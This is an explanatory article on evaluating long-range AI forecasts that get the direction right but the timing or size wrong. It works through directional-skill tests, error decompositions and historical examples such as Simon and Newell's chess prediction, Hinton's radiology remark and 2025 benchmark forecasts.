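# Scoring long-range AI forecasts that get the direction right but the timing wrong

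## How a forecast can be right in direction and wrong in size or date

A long-range forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a prediction, made years or decades ahead, of what AI systems will be able to do or what effects they will have. Researchers have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and many were right about a development but wrong about its date or scale. People who evaluate forecasts therefore grade the direction, size and date of a change separately.

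An early forecast about chess shows how far those grades can diverge. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years. One was that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competition. That took until 1997, thirty years after the deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match, as the blog Conversable Economist (2020) recounts. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails about the chess prediction, Simon still called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons.

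### Basic terms

A forecaster gets the direction right if the quantity ends on the predicted side of a stated reference, which may be its last known value, its trend or the consensus of other forecasters. The same forecast can be right relative to one reference and wrong relative to another. Suppose a test score is 20%, most forecasters expect 50% in two years, and one expects 30%. If the score reaches 60%, the forecaster who expected 30% was right that it would rise but wrong that it would end below the consensus.

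The size error is the gap between the forecast value and the actual value on the same date, here 30 percentage points. The timing error is the gap between the forecast date for a level or event and the date it actually came. A forecast is too early if its date falls before the event and too late if it falls after. In everyday speech, people tend to describe the event rather than the forecast, so they would say the chess computer was late, which means Simon and Newell's forecast was too early.

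A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it refers to. Simon and Newell were off by thirty years on a ten-year horizon, which is much worse than being off by thirty years on a hundred-year horizon.

To judge skill, an evaluator also needs a baseline, which is a simple rule for the forecaster to beat, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Most measures of AI ability have risen for years, so someone who predicts only that they will keep rising will probably be right about the direction but no better than the "trend continues" baseline.

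### Forecasts of a value and forecasts of a date

Some forecasters fix the date and predict the value. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several of his own forecasts of this kind. On a forecasting panel that he joined in August 2025, he estimated that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had the direction right, and he was right to be more optimistic than most of the panel, but by September his estimate was 62 points too low. His timing was also wrong, because AI passed 32% at least a year earlier than he predicted.

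Over a short period, the size error is roughly the timing error multiplied by the rate of change. FrontierMath scores rose 54 points in about nine months, or six points a month, so a forecaster who drew the right curve six months late would have missed by about 36 points. On a quantity that gains two points a year, the same delay would produce an error of one point. A small miss on a slow-moving quantity can therefore reflect a delay of years, while a much larger miss on a fast-moving benchmark can reflect only a few months.

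Other forecasters define a milestone and predict its arrival date, the date it is first met. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median answer for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize), was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers' median was about 28 years too late. Their forecast has no size error because a problem is either solved or unsolved.

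An evaluator can score a value forecast on the date it names, but can measure the full error of an arrival-date forecast only once the event happens, which it may never do. Until then, the evaluator knows only the minimum error. In 1980, for example, Simon and Newell were known to be at least thirteen years too early. This can skew any tally made before all the events have happened. Among forecasts that name a date still in the future, an evaluator can grade only those that were too late, because only their events have already happened.

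A single named year can also be either the forecaster's mode, the most likely date, or their median, the date with half of the probability before it. The two can differ when a forecaster sees a fair chance of something soon and a long tail of slower possibilities. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and the remaining 45% later or never. The mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2030, so an arrival in 2030 is three years late if scored against the mode but on time if scored against the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress, saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Simon and Newell's "within ten years" set a deadline instead, so their forecast would have been correct if a computer had become champion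 in year three.

### Resolution criteria

To date an event, an evaluator needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when it happened. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied expert forecasts since the 1980s, applies a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The question defined the event as an official declaration, backed by evidence of at least one verifiable test explosion. Although this wording was careful, they still tested how the scores would change if they recoded outcomes to address complaints about it.

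Simon and Newell's chess milestone nearly passes the test. Deep Blue won a match rather than the world title, but few people would move the date far from 1997. Their prediction that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" fails, because the date it came true depends on how much of the work the machine must do and what "important" means. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra. Todd reports that AI solved hundreds of important open problems in 2026. Depending on which of these counts, the prediction was nine, twenty-nine or fifty-nine years too early. Simon and Newell also expected machines to handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", which gives no date from which to measure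 a timing error.

Vague wording also makes it easier for forecasters to back away from a forecast. In 2010 a group of economists, journalists and financiers wrote to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, that the bank's planned asset purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". Their letter, the Manhattan Institute's *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, gives no inflation rate or date. According to Uneasy Money's *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke*, when high inflation did not follow, signatories replied that they had only warned of a risk, which nobody can refute from the letter's wording.

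### The "off on timing" defence

Clear criteria do not end the argument, because a forecaster can admit the date was wrong and deny that it matters. Tetlock often met this reply in the research for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Cato Unbound, he recruited some 280 experts, who made about 28,000 predictions. They typically assigned probabilities to three outcomes, such as economic growth below, within or above a given band. Collins stresses in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely did better than giving each outcome a one-third chance, and that they did worse than simple rules extending the recent past. They were also overconfident. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

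Tetlock catalogued what experts said when their predictions failed. CXO Advisory lists three of these defences from Tetlock's book: the expert was only off on timing, the outcome was a close call, or luck intervened. Collins notes that experts commonly pleaded a near miss for themselves, but almost none asked for the same leniency towards others whose predicted events had not occurred. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones. The foxes scored better, and the gap did not close when Tetlock adjusted the scoring to give the hedgehogs credit for near misses and for erring on the side of safety.

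Some hedgehogs argued that Tetlock's questions covered too short a period. They said that particular events might be hard to predict, but irreversible trends would prove them right in the long run. Only a few of them could be right, however long Tetlock waited, because they held opposed ideologies and expected opposed trends.

Claiming to be wrong only about timing becomes an excuse when the forecaster can keep moving the date. In 2001 the lawyer Gordon Chang wrote that the People's Republic of China had "five years, perhaps ten, before it falls". According to Outside the Beltway's *China's Coming Collapse*, when the ten years ran out he admitted the error, said he was off by only one year, and moved the date to 2012. The Communist Party still governs China in 2026.

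Extra time also makes a forecast more likely to come true, even if the forecaster has no insight. If an event has the same independent chance *f* of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% annual risk, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. If the annual chance is 5%, someone who picked such an event at random and predicted it within ten years would have a 40% chance of being right, rising to 87% if the deadline were extended by thirty years.

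### When the defence is fair

A forecaster can understand what drives a development and misjudge only how long it will take. Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters to structural engineers, who cannot predict exactly when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the slope, the soil and the foundation affect the risk. A forecaster's claim to have been wrong only about timing is worth considering if the forecaster stated a mechanism, had a rival who forecast something different, and set a margin of error in advance.

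If a forecaster doesn't say how an event will come about, its late arrival may be a coincidence. The event should also happen roughly as the forecaster described, and the chess prediction fits this requirement only moderately well. Simon and Newell based it on heuristic problem solving, in which programs simulate the rules of thumb people use when they have no systematic method. Deep Blue also used heuristics, but much of its strength came from searching enormous numbers of positions on hardware far more powerful than any that existed in 1957.

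The rival matters because credit is relative. The following probabilities are invented, for an event that an optimist expects within ten years:

| | Within ten years | In the thirty years after that | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Patient rival | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Sceptical rival | 20% | 10% | 70% |

Suppose an observer starts out thinking the optimist and one of the rivals are equally likely to be right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, compares the probabilities that the two gave to what then happened. If ten years pass without the event, the ratio of optimist to rival is 20 to 80, and confidence in the optimist should fall from 50% to 20%. If the event then arrives in year forty, the ratio for the full record is 15 to 40 against the patient rival, which leaves confidence in the optimist at 27%. Against the sceptic, it is 15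 to 10, which leaves confidence at 60%. The same late arrival can therefore leave confidence in the optimist above or below where it started, depending on what the rival expected.

Real experts revise their forecasts less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Collins reports that when results surprised them, Tetlock's foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance, and his hedgehogs 19%. In the example, an optimist who ought to drop thirty points after ten years without the predicted event would drop about six if they revised like a typical hedgehog.

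A tolerance is the number of years of error that still counts as a near hit, and forecasters have to set it before the result is known. Chang's one extra year looked modest only because he chose it after the deadline. Simon and Newell set no tolerance in 1957, and thirty years would have been an odd tolerance for a ten-year forecast. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate such terms beforehand as "reputational bets". Each side commits to how far a given outcome should change its mind, and a scorecard gives both sides a reason to honour the bet.

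In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the neural-network method behind current AI), said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would obviously outperform these doctors, who interpret medical scans, within five years. The remark appears in The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), and a fuller version in The New Republic includes the hedge "It might be 10 years". According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*, Hinton said in May 2025 that he had been speaking purely about image analysis and had been wrong on timing but not direction, which is almost exactly how Tetlock words the timing plea.

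Hinton was arguably right about the direction of image analysis. He named the mechanism, deep learning, and *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and in some cases draft a preliminary interpretation. This is substantial progress towards his forecast that AI would outperform radiologists, but it falls short of that. He was wrong about the direction of demand for radiologists, which his advice about training concerned. An economist told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over ten years and that there is still a shortage. The technicians who run the scanners are also scarce, and *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) gives a shortfall of 600 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

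In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans recalls finding Hinton's argument compelling at the time. But he and his co-authors concluded in their book *Prediction Machines* that people would keep five roles in medical imaging in at least the short and medium term, including interpreting the machine's output and overriding its recommendation. Their forecast fits the decade better than Hinton's, which earns a good deal of credit for the technology but very little for the career advice. The only tolerance Hinton offered in advance was an extension from five years to ten, which has now run out. He narrowed the claim to image analysis nine years after making it.

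### Why dates matter for alignment research

Timing errors matter to people who plan alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If they know only that AI will become far more capable, they know the research is worth doing but not which projects to choose. A theoretical programme that needs fifteen years makes sense if the systems it concerns are thirty years away. If they are three years away, methods that apply to present models are probably a better choice, and there may be no time to train new researchers. At the end of 2024, a planner who relied on the surveyed researchers' median would have expected about thirty years to prepare for AI that could solve important open problems in mathematics, but would have had less than two. Predicting change too early can also do harm. The radiologist who wrote in The New Republic knew at least a few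 people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's, and radiology is now short of staff.

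## Testing whether a forecaster called the direction better than chance

A forecast that missed its date can still get credit for its direction, but only if the direction was hard to predict. Economists test this by comparing forecasts with baselines that need no insight. *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts* (2024) lists the two usual baselines, which are always giving the same answer and guessing at random.

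### The two-by-two table

Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions about AI, each time predicting whether a result will land above or below the consensus forecast. An evaluator can sort the answers into four cells. The numbers here are invented:

| | Result above consensus | Result below consensus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "above" | 10 (hits) | 2 (false alarms) | 12 |
| Forecast "below" | 4 (misses) | 4 (correct rejections) | 8 |
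| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The forecaster was right 14 times out of 20, or 70%. But 14 of the 20 results were above the consensus, so someone who answered "above" every time would also have scored 70%.

To separate the two, the evaluator calculates a rate for each column. The hit rate, H, is the share of "above" results that the forecaster called correctly, which is 10/14, or 0.71. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of "below" results that the forecaster called "above", which is 2/6, or 0.33. The measure of skill is H minus F, here 0.38.

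A forecaster whose answers are unrelated to the results will score about zero. If they say "above" a fraction *q* of the time, they will on average say it for a fraction *q* of the "above" results and the same fraction of the "below" results, so H and F both equal *q*. For someone who always says "above", both are 1. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who is always wrong scores −1. A forecaster can also score higher than another despite being less accurate. One who called all six "below" results correctly but only seven of the 14 "above" results would have an accuracy of 65% and an H minus F of 0.50, compared with 70% and zero for always saying "above".

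Meteorologists call H minus F the Kuipers score, and *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* links it to the tests that finance researchers use. In *FEP*, a manual for forecast-evaluation software, Tarassow and Schreiber (2018) calculate this score for professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The forecasters predicted every year in which growth sped up (H = 1) and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other years (F = 0.1), so they scored 0.9. Some authors use "hit rate" to mean overall accuracy.

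### How often luck would do as well

The example has only six "below" results, so one different answer would move F by 17 points. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often a forecaster with no skill would score 0.38 or better. By convention, researchers call a result significant if luck would produce it less than 5% of the time.

Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance*, developed a test for investment managers. The forecaster predicts whether stocks will return more than riskless securities, but not by how much. The test adds H, the forecaster's chance of being right when stocks do better, to 1 − F, the chance of being right when stocks do worse. If the sum is 1, H equals F and the forecasts are worthless, because an investor who heard them would have no reason to change their view of the market. In the example, the sum is 1.38.

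A sum below 1 would mean that the forecaster is systematically wrong, and an investor could profit by betting against the forecasts. Henriksson and Merton thought this unlikely in practice, since a forecaster with enough insight to be reliably wrong would presumably notice. They therefore preferred a one-sided test, which detects only results better than chance.

The test keeps the row and column totals fixed. Imagine writing the 20 results on cards and drawing eight at random to label "below". The probability that exactly *k* of those eight are among the six results that really fell below the consensus is

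C(6, *k*) × C(14, 8 − *k*) / C(20, 8)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A random draw would catch 2.4 of the six on average, and the forecaster caught four. Adding the probabilities for four, five and six gives 13.7%, so luck would do at least this well about one time in seven.

A later test, from Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, compares accuracy with the accuracy to expect if forecasts and results were unrelated. Let *N* be the number of questions, *y* the share of results that were "above" (0.7) and *x* the share of forecasts that were "above" (0.6). In the notation of the same two economists' follow-up, *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables* (2006), slightly simplified, the calculation has five steps:

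1. Accuracy: A = 14/20 = 0.70.
2. Chance agreement: A₀ = *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54.
3. Variance of accuracy under chance: V₁ = A₀(1 − A₀)/*N* = 0.01242.
4. Variance of the chance-agreement estimate: V₂ = [(2*y* − 1)²*x*(1 − *x*) + (2*x* − 1)²*y*(1 − *y*)]/*N* + 4*xy*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)/*N*² = 0.00284.
5. Test statistic: PT = (A − A₀)/√(V₁ − V₂) = 0.16/0.0979 = 1.64, or 1.635 to three decimals.

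The fourth step is needed because the evaluator has to estimate chance agreement from the same 20 questions. The gap between accuracy and chance agreement equals 2*y*(1 − *y*)(H − F), so the statistic is zero exactly when H equals F.

For a forecaster with no skill, the statistic follows the standard normal distribution when there are many questions. The example falls just short of the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645, because a forecaster with no skill would score at least as high 5.1% of the time.

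The Henriksson-Merton figure of 13.7% is much less favourable. The test is exact for the given totals, but the number of correct calls can only change in whole steps. If the forecaster had caught five of the six "below" results instead of four, with the same totals, the figure would have dropped to 1.8%, with no possible result in between. These jumps make the test cautious in small samples. The Pesaran-Timmermann test relies on a smooth curve that describes 20 questions only roughly. The record is promising but too short to establish skill.

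Greer (2003), in *Directional accuracy tests of long-term interest rate forecasts*, examined one-year forecasts by *The Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists. Few of them individually predicted the direction of interest rates better than chance at the 5% level. Even those few may have been lucky, because about one in twenty forecasters with no skill will pass a 5% test. The panel's pooled forecasts did pass, and both the Henriksson-Merton and Pesaran-Timmermann tests indicated that they would be valuable to a user. Business and academic economists did about equally well.

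### Why direction can matter more than error size

Firms pay for professional forecasts even when the usual measures of error suggest that a naive model would do about as well. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, tried to explain this by comparing those measures with the profits the forecasts would have generated, but found only very weak relationships between them. They found that profit was more strongly related to getting the direction right, according to *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a teaching guide from The Economics Network.

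The guide gives an extreme example of how a forecast can get the direction right and still have a large error. A variable rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster predicts a fall of 0.5 and misses by 1, while another predicts a rise of 100.5 and misses by 100. An investor who only has to decide whether to buy or sell should listen to the second forecaster, despite the larger error.

*Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) also found that profit was more closely related to getting the direction right than to the size of the error, but argued that the right direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. For example, a trader who buys a currency that rises by 1% loses money if holding it means giving up 2% in interest. The trader needs to predict whether the rise will exceed 2%, which is a question of direction relative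 to 2% instead of zero.

### Weighting calls by the size of the move

The two-by-two table counts every correct call equally, whether the result was just above the consensus or far above it. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (Blaskowitz and Herwartz, 2011) proposes scoring forecasts by both the direction and the size of the outcome.

In a simple version, the evaluator adds the distance between the result and the consensus for each correct call and subtracts it for each wrong one. Suppose the forecaster in the example was right about 14 results that were an average of 3 points from the consensus, and wrong about 6 that were an average of 10 points away. The total is 42 minus 60, or −18. The forecaster was right 70% of the time, but the total is negative because the results it got wrong were, on average, much farther from the consensus.

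These differences can be very large in AI forecasts. On FrontierMath, the best score in September 2026 was more than 62 points above what most of Todd's panel had expected for the end of the year. Under this scoring, a wrong call on that question would cancel out 20 correct calls on questions where the result was 3 points from the consensus.

Blaskowitz and Herwartz also show that their approach is less sensitive to outlying forecasts than traditional error measures are. In the simple version above, this is because the weight depends only on the result, so someone who predicts an absurdly large rise gets the same score as someone who predicts a modest one.

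An evaluator can use more than two categories to penalise absurd forecasts. Eransus and Novales (2014), in *A statistical test for forecast evaluation under a discrete loss function*, divide changes into large falls, small falls, small rises and large rises. They imagine three models that each make 100 forecasts. One always gets the direction wrong, one always gets the direction right but the size wrong, and one is perfect. A standard chi-square test gives all three the same statistic because it checks only whether forecasts and results are related. The four-category Pesaran-Timmermann test distinguishes the perfect model but gives the other two identical statistics, because it counts only forecasts that match the exact category.

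Eransus and Novales solve this by assigning a penalty to each combination of forecast and result. In one of their examples, the penalty is 0 for a perfect match, 1 for the right direction with the wrong size, and 2 or 3 for the wrong direction. Forecasts unrelated to the results would average 1.5. The model that gets only the direction right averages 1, so it counts as useful, as does the perfect model, which averages 0. The model that always gets the direction wrong averages 2.5, so it does not. The user has to choose the penalties in advance, which Eransus and Novales consider an advantage because the right penalties depend on what the forecasts are for.

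### When questions share a cause

All of these tests become unreliable if the evaluator treats related results as independent evidence. Suppose each of the 20 questions in the example were paired with a second question about a nearly identical benchmark, and the two always gave the same result. The evaluator would have 40 questions, and every number in the table would double. H minus F would still be 0.38, but the Pesaran-Timmermann statistic would rise from 1.64 to 2.28. The chance of doing this well by luck would appear to fall from 5.1% to 1.1% on that test, and from 13.7% to 2.9% on the Henriksson-Merton test. The forecaster would then pass both tests without showing any more skill.

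Economic data have a similar problem over time, called serial correlation, because years of strong growth tend to follow one another. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, used simulations to check the chi-square test, the Pesaran-Timmermann test and Fisher's exact test, which uses the same calculation as Henriksson and Merton's test. With serially correlated data, all three indicate skill where there is none much more often than they should. The paper proposes a bootstrap, in which the evaluator resamples the data to create many artificial records and counts how often chance produces one as good as the real record.

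Pesaran and Timmermann suggest another correction in their 2006 paper. The evaluator codes "above" as 1 and "below" as 0, then uses a regression to estimate how much more often results are "above" when the forecast was "above" than when it was "below". In the example, this is 10/12 minus 4/8, or 33 percentage points. The evaluator then calculates the margin of error with a method that allows for correlation between neighbouring periods. The correction made an important difference when Pesaran and Timmermann applied their methods to professional forecasts of US economic growth.

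AI results probably depend on each other, both across benchmarks and over time. A single new model can raise scores on many benchmarks in the same week, and the causes of faster-than-expected progress in one year may continue into the next. A list of 20 AI questions may therefore contain only a few independent tests of a forecaster's judgement. *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts* (Bürgi, 2025) presents new tests, including one for small samples with serial dependence, which comes closest to this situation. Applied to a survey of euro-dollar exchange rate forecasts, the tests found predictive accuracy in some cases, but the forecasters did not beat a simple statistical model.

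### Why "up" says little about AI

A more basic problem for these tests is that most measures of AI capability rise steadily. The usual measure, the best score so far on a benchmark, can only rise or stay the same.

Suppose the 20 questions had asked whether the best score on each of 20 benchmarks would be higher in two years, and all 20 rose. A forecaster who said "up" every time would be 100% accurate. H would be 1, but F would be undefined (zero divided by zero), because every score rose and no false alarm was possible. If one score had stayed the same, F would also be 1, and H minus F would be zero.

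The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic is undefined when all the forecasts or all the results fall on the same side, because its formula then divides by zero. The Henriksson-Merton test still produces a p-value, but it is always 1, meaning that luck would do at least as well every time. Even if the forecaster had said "up" 19 times and "down" once, neither test could detect skill if every score rose.

To test a forecaster's skill at calling the direction, an evaluator needs to compare results with a reference level they could plausibly land above or below. Someone who said in 2016 that AI would be better at reading medical scans in 2026 was right, but so was nearly everyone else who considered the question. Asking more questions like that one wouldn't help the evaluator tell skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

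Economists already choose such references. *Robust Tests for Convergence Clubs* (2018) points out that a directional forecast concerns whether a series will rise relative to a chosen reference, which need not be zero. Henriksson and Merton compared stocks with the return on riskless securities, because stocks usually rise in the long run. Tarassow and Schreiber tested whether economic growth was higher than the year before, which is a harder question than whether the economy grew.

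For AI, the equivalent is a reference path, a line giving an expected value for each future date. The forecaster then predicts whether progress will be faster or slower than the path. The path could follow the consensus forecast or continue the recent trend, which can also serve as a baseline for numerical scores.

### How the reference changes who was right

The choice of path can decide who gets the credit. Consider an invented measure of the longest task, in hours, that AI can do reliably. Two years ago it was one hour and today it is three. Three forecasters predict its value two years from now, and the result turns out to be six hours:

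| Reference | Value in two years | Cautious forecaster (4 hours) | Middle forecaster (5.5 hours) | Bold forecaster (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 hours | Right | Right | Right |
| Same number of hours added | 5 hours | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Consensus forecast | 6.5 hours | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Same rate of multiplication | 9 hours | Right | Right | Right |

The cautious and bold forecasters both missed by two hours. If the reference is the trend in hours added, the bold forecaster was right to expect faster progress and the cautious one was wrong. If the reference is the consensus, the cautious forecaster was right and the bold one was wrong. The trend is also ambiguous, because the earlier rise can be described as a gain of two hours or as a tripling. Progress was then faster than another two-hour gain but slower than another tripling, so two people could look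 at the same result and disagree about whether AI had sped up.

Whether a forecast about jobs got the direction right can also depend on the reference path. Hinton was wrong about the direction of demand for radiologists if the reference is no change. But if their number had been on course to grow by 20% over the decade, a defender could say he was right because the actual growth of about 10% fell short of that trend. Hinton gave no reference path in 2016, and his advice to stop training radiologists implied a much larger change than slightly slower growth.

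A forecaster should therefore name the reference when making the forecast, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can usually find one that makes them right. The reference should also fit what people disagree about. A trend is suitable if they disagree about whether progress will speed up, while the consensus is better for testing whether a forecaster knew something others did not.

### Forecasters who always expect faster progress

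The consensus can also be wrong in the same direction for years, as it was when many AI forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. If all 20 results beat the consensus and an optimist said "above" every time, F and the Pesaran-Timmermann statistic are undefined, as they were for "up". Giving the optimist no credit would seem unfair, since the optimist correctly called the direction of the consensus's error all 20 times.

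H minus F measures whether a forecaster can tell which results will land above the reference and which below. The optimist claimed instead that the consensus was generally too low. An evaluator can test that claim if each consensus forecast is a median. If the consensus were right, each result would then have an even chance of landing above its forecast, and the probability that all 20 would do so is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

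That figure treats the results as 20 separate coin flips. If one cause, such as an unexpected improvement in how companies train models, raised all 20 scores, the optimist's success is closer to winning a single bet at even odds. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two cases, depending on how many separate causes affected the scores. Questions about different domains and periods help to distinguish the cases, especially if the optimist also predicts where progress will be slow.

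An evaluator can test dates the same way, by checking whether a milestone arrived before or after the consensus date. On the survey question about unsolved mathematical problems, the researchers' median date was about 2054. Anyone who gave an earlier date, whether 2027 or 2053, called the direction correctly.

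## Measuring the size of the error

Two forecasters can both be right that a score will beat the consensus, even if one misses the result by 2 points and the other by 40. To measure misses like these, an evaluator subtracts each forecast from its result. The average of these differences is the mean error, in which misses in opposite directions cancel out. The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences, so misses don't cancel and a 20-point miss counts four times as much as a 10-point miss. Its square root is a typical error in the original units.

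### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so these respondents as a group already expected fast progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast on each question is the median of the respondents' own medians.

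Four of the questions asked for the best score on a benchmark marked from 0 to 100%:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20.0 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
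| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |

A positive error means AI did better than the forecast. The mean error is 6.55 points, the mean squared error is 152.4, and its square root is 12.3 points. A fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, tests machine-learning research on a scale that goes above 1. Its forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported score of about 24%. Binksmith and colleagues note that this was already higher than the median earlier forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that forecasts made after the announcement were somewhat too high. The combined median was within a point of the result because it mixed these with earlier forecasts that were far too low.

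### Theil's three parts

The economist Henri Theil showed how to split the mean squared error into parts with different causes. Polasek, in *Forecast Evaluations for Multiple Time Series*, calls them bias, variance and noise. Let M₁ and M₂ be the averages of the forecasts and the results, S₁ and S₂ their standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread around their average), and *r* the correlation between forecasts and results. Then

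mean squared error = (M₁ − M₂)² + (S₁ − S₂)² + 2(1 − *r*) × S₁ × S₂

The bias part, (M₁ − M₂)², is the square of the mean error. It is large when the forecasts are generally too high or too low, and adding the same amount to all of them would remove it.

The unequal-spread part, (S₁ − S₂)², is large when the forecasts vary much more or much less than the results. Someone who predicts 60% for every benchmark has a spread of zero, even if 60% is the right average.

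The remaining part comes from imperfect correlation. It is large when a forecaster is wrong about which results will be relatively high and which relatively low. No general adjustment can fix that, because fixing it requires knowing more about the individual questions.

For the four benchmarks, the calculation is:

| Part | Calculation | Value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | (62.5 − 69.05)² | 42.9 | 28% |
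| Unequal spread | (17.05 − 16.77)² | 0.1 | less than 0.1% |
| Imperfect correlation | 2 × (1 − 0.8086) × 17.05 × 16.77 | 109.4 | 72% |

Most of the error therefore came from misjudging the benchmarks relative to one another. Respondents expected SWE-bench Verified to finish 26 points above Cybench, but Cybench finished one point higher. Epoch AI looked at the few dozen written explanations and suggests that respondents misjudged Cybench because some did not extend the existing trend and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high cybersecurity scores. The survey also told respondents that the best score was 35%, because the organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

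Four results are too few to show that respondents generally forecast too low. Without Cybench, the share due to bias falls from 28% to 6%. With all four results, it would be 20% if OSWorld's score were still the 66.3% that Epoch AI recorded before a late correction. If the four questions were drawn independently from a larger set, the 95% confidence interval for the average error would run from an overestimate of 13 points to an underestimate of 26. The real uncertainty is greater because the four scores have causes in common.

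Economists also usually apply Theil's split to one quantity over many years. Here it covers four quantities in one year, so the correlation of 0.81 measures how well respondents ranked the benchmarks, not whether they can anticipate fast and slow years. But the four results are evidence against the idea that people with short timelines wildly overestimated benchmark progress in 2025.

### Checking for errors a forecaster could correct

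Another test looks for a consistent relationship between forecasts and results. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fit a straight line through past records:

result = *a* + *b* × forecast + remaining error

If a forecaster has no habitual error that a straight line can capture, the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. The evaluator tests both conditions together because a forecaster can meet one and still have a habitual error. A slope of 1 with an intercept of 5 means results are always about 5 points higher than forecast. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too spread out, so the forecaster should move the high ones down relative to the low ones.

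Mincer and Zarnowitz examined several sets of business forecasts for 1953 to 1963. One set of forecasts of US gross national product was too low by $10.8 billion on average, and this bias made up 39% of its mean squared error. In another set, bias accounted for only 5% of the error, but 55% came from a slope of 0.925. When that group's forecast was $100 billion higher, actual GNP was on average $92.5 billion higher. Both groups could have improved later forecasts by using the fitted line to adjust them, as long as their methods and the economy did not change much.

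Most of the sets failed the joint test. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) reports the same test on quarterly surveys of US forecasters since 1968. The inflation forecasts did very badly and tended strongly to be too low, while forecasts of several other variables did much better.

For the four AI benchmarks, the fitted line is 19.4 + 0.80 × forecast, which would turn a forecast of 88% into 89% and a forecast of 40% into 51%. The line is too uncertain to use for correcting the next survey. With only four points, even a forecaster with no habitual error would produce a departure at least this large about 64% of the time.

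A high correlation is also weak evidence of forecasting skill. Mincer and Zarnowitz found correlations close to 1 for gross national product and consumption, and attributed them to the strong upward trends in both. An upward trend would likewise raise the correlation for forecasts of a single AI benchmark over several years.

### Theil's U

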